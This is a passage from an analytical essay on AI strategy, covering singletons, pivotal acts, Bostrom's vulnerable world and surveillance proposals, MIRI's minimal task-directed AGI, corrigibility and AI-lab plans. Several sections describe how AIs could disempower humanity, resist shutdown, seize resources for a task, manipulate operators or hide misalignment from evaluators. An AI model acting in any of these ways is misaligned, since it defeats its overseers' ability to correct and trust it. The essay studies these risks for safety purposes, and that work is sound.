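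A world like that has several agencies at the highest level, so it isn't a singleton. But it could break down because of a secret project, a miscalculation or a change of government. If the chance of a breakdown were 1% each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. A balance of power might therefore last long enough for people to solve alignment, but it is unlikely to last forever.

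The second premise is stronger. If a government with nuclear weapons can destroy the authority, it can also end the ban. An authority that is certain to enforce the ban must therefore be able to survive anything its opponents do. But it doesn't have to win every other kind of dispute with them, so the third premise is doubtful.

A hypothetical inspectorate's only job is to enforce a ban on AGI. Its inspectors may enter any data centre or chip factory in the world and destroy what they find there. Governments still set taxes, run schools and fight over borders as they please.

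The inspectorate doesn't have Bostrom's second power, since it controls neither taxation nor territory. Bostrom's examples suggest that a singleton's domain is the region it rules, not a single subject such as AI, even if the inspectorate controls that subject completely. If controlling one subject were enough, the organisation that sets the rules for international mail would be a singleton too. The inspectorate also can't solve the other coordination problems that interest Bostrom, such as arms races in other weapons.

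The inspectorate has more trouble with the first power, because somebody has to pay the inspectors and protect them. If governments do this, they can also stop, and the ban lasts only as long as they want it to. If the inspectorate raises its own money and has an army that can defeat any government, it is already taxing people and could take whatever territory it liked. It could not guarantee the ban without also gaining much of the second power.

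The inspectors' job would also grow if cheaper training methods forced them to monitor home computers and scientific papers. An authority that decides who may own a computer and what scientists may publish controls major features of the world, even if its legal mandate is still brief.

Using a machine to enforce the ban would not necessarily avoid these problems. Yudkowsky's imaginary system for melting GPUs could keep working with nobody in charge, and a simple automatic block would not be a government. But if the ban had to last forever, the machine would need to recognise new kinds of chips and defeat people who tried to disable it, which would require making decisions much as an agency does. And if somebody could lift the block, they would control the most important technology in the world.

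Readers of Grace's notes discussed a very similar case in 2014. One suggested that a singleton could do nothing except prevent abrupt changes in how life evolves. Christiano replied that such a limited singleton would not be very important, and that he wasn't sure what it would mean. Another reader, Sebastian Hagen, described an AI that would block existential catastrophes, for example by sabotaging a hostile AI project or containing the resulting AI, and otherwise let human development continue normally. Hagen considered this AI a singleton because he thought the term depends on who has ultimate power, regardless of how much they use it.

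Hagen's reading fits Bostrom's definition, because both of Bostrom's powers are abilities and one of his own examples is a superintelligence that hardly anyone notices. So two authorities could enforce the same ban and only one of them be a singleton. A superintelligence that could run the whole world is a singleton even if it enforces only a single rule. An inspectorate that can do nothing except enforce the ban is not a singleton, and its lack of other abilities also means it can't guarantee that the ban will last. Making a ban certain to hold forever against every opponent would require something very close to a singleton, but making it likely to hold for thirty years would not.

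### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also considers what it would take to control dangerous technologies in general. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

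He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it too. They could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained all over the landscape. Some people would have used the bomb for extortion or revenge, and others just to see what would happen.

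The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

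- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

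Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

AGI could be a black ball in more than one way. If it became cheap enough, small groups could use it to cause a catastrophe, as with the glass bomb, and preventing this would take better policing. AGI could also be dangerous even if only a few powerful actors could afford it. Bostrom notes that a race to superintelligence might force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to a developer willing to take bigger risks. If governments were racing, solving this problem would take global governance, because policing within each country would not solve it.

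Bostrom's terms also separate two ways of ending the acute risk period. A vulnerability *closes* when, for example, protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. The world is *stabilised* if the vulnerability remains but better policing or governance keeps it from causing a catastrophe. Strong defences against unaligned AI would close the vulnerability. A treaty that stopped everyone from building AGI would stabilise the world, but people would have to enforce it until the vulnerability closed.

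Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilise the world would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. A world with such a system and an authority strong enough to impose it on every country would be very hard to distinguish from a singleton.

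A pivotal act in the standard case deals with only one black ball, so it may need much less. As long as AGI requires a large data centre, inspectors can watch the data centres and ignore everybody else. Bostrom similarly argues that the capacity to handle the very worst problems need not include the capacity to make states cooperate on anything else. It might even consist of one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on all other states in a sufficiently dire emergency.

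Bostrom complicates this in a footnote, where he writes that if one actor is strong enough to impose its will on everyone else, the world presumably already has a weak or latent kind of global governance. This supports Hagen's view that ultimate power changes the world order even when nobody uses it. Other countries would start taking the superpower's wishes into account long before the emergency.

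Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid creating such power unnecessarily, but it might not leave enough time. International negotiations can take decades, while a newly discovered vulnerability might require a response within days. Bostrom suggests that people could build a surveillance system in advance but not use it fully until it was needed. He concedes that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it that way.

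### Catastrophe and rescue

An AI doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage to cause an existential catastrophe. If it killed everyone with a disease and then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations, it would never have dominated the world.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, argues that the older literature concentrated too much on a single AI with a decisive advantage. Such an AI would be easy to reason about. It would be almost certain to succeed if it tried to take over, so it wouldn't have to consider the consequences of failure. It could also choose from many methods, so it would probably find one it didn't mind using, even if it was reluctant to use others.

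Carlsmith treats this as the extreme case of what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity remains in control only because people restrict what AIs can do, because the AIs don't try to take power, or through some combination of the two. Several AIs might then be able to disempower humanity together even if none could do it alone. They might also do it without coordinating, if each independently stopped following instructions.

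Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage, because other powerful AIs would help monitor it and strengthen the world's defences. But people would depend on those other AIs, which might be dangerous too. He therefore expects the broader kind of vulnerability to be much harder to avoid.

It might also be too late to prevent a catastrophe long before any AI was in charge. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

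1. One group has a superhuman AGI safely contained but doesn't know how to align it. Other groups are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
2. Many weaker AIs are making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing progress down, and alignment research is falling behind.
3. AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that companies and governments won't take the risk seriously.

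Nobody in these examples needs a decisive strategic advantage. The first example is the most troubling for anyone who plans a pivotal act with an AGI, because the group has the AGI but still can't use it. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, or might have begun losing it already. In that case no single day would be the point of no return, but it would still be better to act earlier.

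Rescue doesn't need a decisive advantage either, as the doctors and the treaty show, but it usually needs more cooperation than a catastrophe does. One unaligned AGI can be enough for a catastrophe, so a ban has to work on everyone. Suppose twenty groups could build an unaligned AGI, and each has an independent 95% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that all of them obey is only 36%. If enforcement raised each group's chance to 99.9%, the chance that all of them obey would rise to 98%. A single actor with a decisive advantage could provide that enforcement. Without such an actor, enough of the groups would have to agree to enforce the ban on themselves and on the rest.

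A pivotal act that works by building defences or enhancing human intelligence doesn't require everyone to obey. It still has to succeed before the point of no return, and people who wait for a decisive strategic advantage before attempting it may wait too long.

The table collects the relations among the ideas, using Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage and the working definition of a pivotal act.

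| Claim | Verdict | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a decisive advantage will carry out a pivotal act | False | The holder does nothing, or conquers its neighbours and leaves their laboratories open |
| A pivotal act requires a decisive advantage | False in general, but nearly true if one group has to stop armed governments by force | Doctors enhance human intelligence |
| A decisive advantage always leads to a singleton | False, though Bostrom thinks it more likely if the holder is a superintelligent AI | The holder's members fear a power struggle among themselves |
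| A singleton can form only if somebody first has a decisive advantage | False | Everyone adopts the same moral code |
| A singleton prevents unaligned AGI | False | A careless world government builds one |
| Preventing AGI for a few decades requires a singleton | False | Two great powers enforce a ban on each other |
| Preventing AGI everywhere and forever requires a singleton | Nearly true if the ban must be certain to hold | An inspectorate needs its own money and army to survive every opponent |
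| Stabilising the world against every black ball requires a singleton | Nearly true | Worldwide surveillance needs an authority that can impose it on every country |
| An existential catastrophe requires a decisive advantage | False | Several AIs independently stop following instructions |

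## The pivotal act as a specification for a limited AI

A pivotal act can also serve as a design requirement. Arbital's central question about limited AI is which single achievement would be enough for a pivotal act and also allow a much safer design, in which the AI can do that and little else. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but nobody could use either to carry out a pivotal act.

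Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers is one attempt at an answer. The AI has to understand matter extremely well to upload them, but barring it from modelling human minds in detail should make it worse at manipulating its operators.

Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* treats the general question as an open problem and suggests three kinds of restriction that might help. The task could have a result that is exceptionally easy to specify. The task could be one that an AI can do using known algorithms and without modifying itself. Or the AI could have so few options that people can foresee everything it might do, as long as one of those options solves a problem that people can't solve alone. The boxed AI that proves theorems has very few options, but nobody has a plan for using its proofs to save the world.

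Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017) adds a rule for choosing among sufficient acts. The best plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even though another plan's actions may look less risky. For example, an AI that could persuade every government to close its AI laboratories would have to be extremely good at predicting and influencing people, and it could use the same skill on its operators. By this rule, persuasion is a worse plan than building brain scanners, even though it looks gentler. Yudkowsky also applies the rule to the AI's internal workings. Most of its searches for solutions might stay within one field, while searches across every field would be rare, visible to the programmers and possible only with their permission.

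### Steps 5 to 8 of MIRI's reasoning

The first four steps of MIRI's 2017 reasoning run from a good long-run future back to a technology that could end the acute risk period. In the other four, MIRI describes how somebody might get that technology in time:

5. A task-directed AGI, which carries out limited tasks set by its operators, develops the technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the period, and thought a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough.
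6. To get such a system safely, a project builds a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. The project has a lead over its rivals and is careful enough to use the lead well. Its developers also understand how their system works.
8. Leading researchers have already steered the field towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take years to align afterwards.

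Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that this list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Some people had taken it for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was doing research to help with step 8 and was not trying to build an AGI.

Others misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible before switching the system on. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, build in far more safety than seemed necessary, and keep the system's capabilities to a minimum. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out to be much smarter than intended. Limiting capabilities helps because each one is another thing that can go wrong. If each capability had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster,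 an AGI with five of them would have a 77% chance of being safe, and one with twenty would have a 36% chance.

A reader asked whether a project could leave an alignment problem unsolved and run the system at too small a scale for the problem to appear. Bensinger answered that a project relying heavily on this would probably be in a really bad state. He preferred a system that never looks for solutions to the wrong problems over one that looks for them and fails for lack of hardware. An AGI designing a brain scanner should not be working out how to get past its operators, even if it is too weak to succeed.

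MIRI's wording suggests a single aligned AGI that is both minimal and task-directed, rather than a minimal one built first and a task-directed one later. "Task-directed" describes the kind of goal the system has, and "minimal" describes how much it can do.

MIRI said the project in step 7 had to keep its research secret, have enough resources, put alignment first and be committed to the common good. Everyone in the chain of command had to understand the danger, and managers without technical training had to accept a decision by the technical leaders to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

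The project also needs a lead long enough for substantial safety work. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast interview, Yudkowsky worried that an aligned AGI might take two years longer to build than one built carelessly. If so, a careful project with a three-month lead would finish 21 months after a careless rival.

MIRI set an equally demanding standard for understanding a system. Developers had to explain the purpose of all its AGI-level computation, check every assumption behind their case that it was safe, and reject any change that would make it harder to understand. Today's leading models fall far short of this standard. *AGI Ruin* describes them as giant inscrutable matrices, and points out that graphing a model's attention doesn't reveal whether it is planning to kill anyone. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*,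 a participant who thought Yudkowsky was wrong on a related point still accepted this one.

### Following orders or pursuing the good

The alternative to a task-directed AGI is a sovereign AI, which pursues long-term goals without waiting for orders. "Sovereign" here means self-governing, so a sovereign AI isn't necessarily a singleton. An aligned sovereign AI would pursue humanity's good by its own judgement, and nobody could overrule it. One proposed goal is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

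*Task AGI* gives four reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its users what they mean before and during the task.
- It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign AI would presumably improve itself as much as it could.
- It can finish. A limited task takes a limited amount of effort, but an AI can always do more to improve the long-term future.
- Its designers only have to describe how to do the task safely. Explaining "cure cancer", without killing the patients, is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything that people value.

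Together these might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The main disadvantage is that a task-directed AGI keeps taking orders. Operators who used it to stop their rivals could later tell it to make them rich, and the temptation would last for as long as they had it. The people who build a sovereign AI are tempted mainly during development, while they can still change its goal.

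Yudkowsky expects both approaches to fail with current methods. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach to a sovereign AI correctly on the first try. A task-directed AGI has to let people correct it and shut it down, a property called corrigibility. This conflicts with almost any goal, because an AI can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic until it understands the subject, and then trying to make it answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give this answer in training, but the exception probably wouldn't hold on new problems. He still considers the task-directed approach the less hopeless of the two.

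One alignment researcher suspected that a sovereign AI might be easier to get right than a task-directed AGI, because what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, while "without undesirable side effects" depends on a huge number of facts about what people find undesirable. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to extract humanity's real preferences from human judgements, because people can be fooled. Bensinger conceded that a task-directed AGI might be harder in principle, but he didn't think anybody could get a sovereign AI right within a few months or years of the first AGI. He also thought that a sovereign AI that was only 95% right would carry a much greater risk of suffering on an enormous scale than an equally flawed task-directed AGI.

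### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky uses an imaginary task to show how much alignment even a limited AI would need. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, but not necessarily the molecular level, without destroying the world. In a common version, it must then refrain from doing anything else.

The task requires inventing advanced biotechnology, so a weak system can't do it, but it is clearly physically possible. It also raises no deep moral questions, so if the AI killed everyone, the cause would not be unresolved philosophical disagreement about what makes a good life.

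An AI that cared only about completing the task would try to make it as certain as possible that the strawberries were on the plate. It could build other superintelligences to help, prevent people from shutting it down, or surround the plate with giant fortresses. Yudkowsky thinks these problems are a small part of the difficulty, and that the deeper problem is how to give a very capable AI any chosen goal at all. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but people ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading as many copies as possible. He expects current training methods to fail in the same way. In his view, getting the two strawberries safely would be 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%.

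Bensinger considers the strawberry task similar in both difficulty and kind to the pivotal acts he finds most promising. When someone suggested instead testing whether a robot could make coffee in a stranger's home, he answered that this was much easier, because a person could understand everything the robot was doing or even steer it by remote control. That wouldn't be possible with an AI inventing new biotechnology.

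The strawberry task may be harder than a real pivotal act. One critic argued that even a well-aligned AI might fail it, because nearly two people die every second and an AI that cared about them might refuse to stop after making a strawberry. The critic also thought a mind with no goal except copying a strawberry would be very unnatural. Nobody has ever had only that goal, whereas people do care about dogs, which shows that an intelligent mind can at least have that goal. But the task may need less intelligence than Yudkowsky intended. Another participant thought people could solve it with an absurd amount of patient trial and error.

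### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky argues that people can't avoid this level of difficulty by using only weak AI. The argument has three parts:

1. An AI too weak to be dangerous leaves later builders free to build a dangerous one.
2. An AI strong enough to stop them could kill everyone if it were misaligned.
3. People who want to stop later builders with an AI therefore need alignment that holds at a dangerous level of capability.

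Critics of the first premise answer that weak systems could do a great deal indirectly. Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that there may be a "sweet spot" in which AIs can contribute enormously to safety but can't yet take over. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes two feedback loops: one in which AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, and one in which it speeds up alignment research, the evaluation of risks and cooperation between governments. If the second loop outpaced or restrained the first, later builders might have better methods and face stronger defences and stricter governments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also expects many smaller uses of AI to reduce the risk, even though he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

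Yudkowsky replies that such help doesn't stop anybody. He writes that an AI that posted well-sourced scientific arguments all over Twitter would be "cool", but a careless competitor could still carry on. People disagree about whether any act can be weak enough to be safe and still end the danger.

An AI might be able to stop other builders without being dangerous in general, contrary to the second premise. It might understand chemistry far better than any human and know almost nothing about people or computers. Some researchers similarly expect advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited job, rather than a single agent. Yudkowsky doubts that designers can separate abilities so neatly. Nobody could build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, for example, because the same skills work for both.

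*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* accepts that abilities carry over to some extent, but not readily enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. A commenter answered that AI companies now train their models on as many kinds of problem as they can, and quoted Amodei saying that they do this so the models will generalise. Narrow systems may still be possible, but if the commenter is right, the leading companies aren't trying to build them.

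The conclusion that alignment has to hold at a dangerous level of capability seems to imply an enormous jump. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill them, and their methods then have to work on a system that can. According to the post, however, they can make the jump in small steps. The methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, so long as people can handle the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on.

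This is a good reply if problems also appear in small steps. Yudkowsky expects some to appear only at the end, because an AI that can't overpower its operators never has to decide whether to. Small risks also add up. If each new model had a 2% chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing, the chance of getting through twenty models safely would be 67%. Another commenter worried that the warning signs are becoming less reliable. Anthropic's evidence that its models aren't misaligned depends substantially on the models not being capable enough to hide it, and the commenter thought this was starting to become an unsafe assumption.

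People might also try to manage without alignment by checking the AI's plan before carrying it out. Yudkowsky argues that any plan good enough to save the world would depend on facts that people don't know. A thirteenth-century engineer who was shown the design of an air conditioner would not have understood why the air came out cold. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky on most points was less convinced by this one. They thought people could probably understand a design for nanotechnology, but that it might take months or years. A project with a three-month lead would not have that long.

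### What happened to the specification

In 2022 Bensinger recommended that groups at the frontier of AI consider the pivotal acts that would end the acute risk period and choose the one that seemed easiest to align. A reader objected that humanity might need a pivotal act, but these groups were not necessarily the right people to attempt one. The reader thought that a pivotal act would require extremely good judgement, and that the groups had already shown bad judgement by working to make AI more capable.

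By then, MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment. Nate Soares, its executive director, had written in December 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky had looked for a better direction but hadn't found one that seemed promising enough for the whole organisation to pursue.

In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main goal. The newest language models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so the time left for alignment looked even shorter. Politicians were also more receptive. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan it knew of. If governments weren't ready to stop AI development, it wanted them to at least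 build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later.

The safe-but-useless argument assumes that people need an AI to stop the later builders, so it doesn't apply to a halt. Governments that agree to a halt can stop their own developers, though they may still have to force other countries to join. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading people, and then leave alignment to the enhanced people. They would resemble Arbital's fifty researchers, but people would have to build the uploading technology without an AGI.

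Judging by the main proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, AI companies have not publicly adopted the specification either. Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier addresses the danger from other developers, but none of its three steps gives an AI the job of stopping them. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss doesn't either, and it would restrain only the labs that accepted it.

One participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* summarised Anthropic's alignment plan as trying every available method and hoping this will be good enough once a model can start improving itself. That model would also help invent alignment methods for its successors. This is a critic's summary, but even if such a plan worked perfectly, it would produce an aligned AI without specifying what that AI should do about a rival's unaligned one.

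A laboratory might have chosen a pivotal act and kept it secret, since announcing one could provoke governments and competitors. But unless a laboratory says what its AI is for, outsiders can't judge whether the AI has more capabilities than the task requires.
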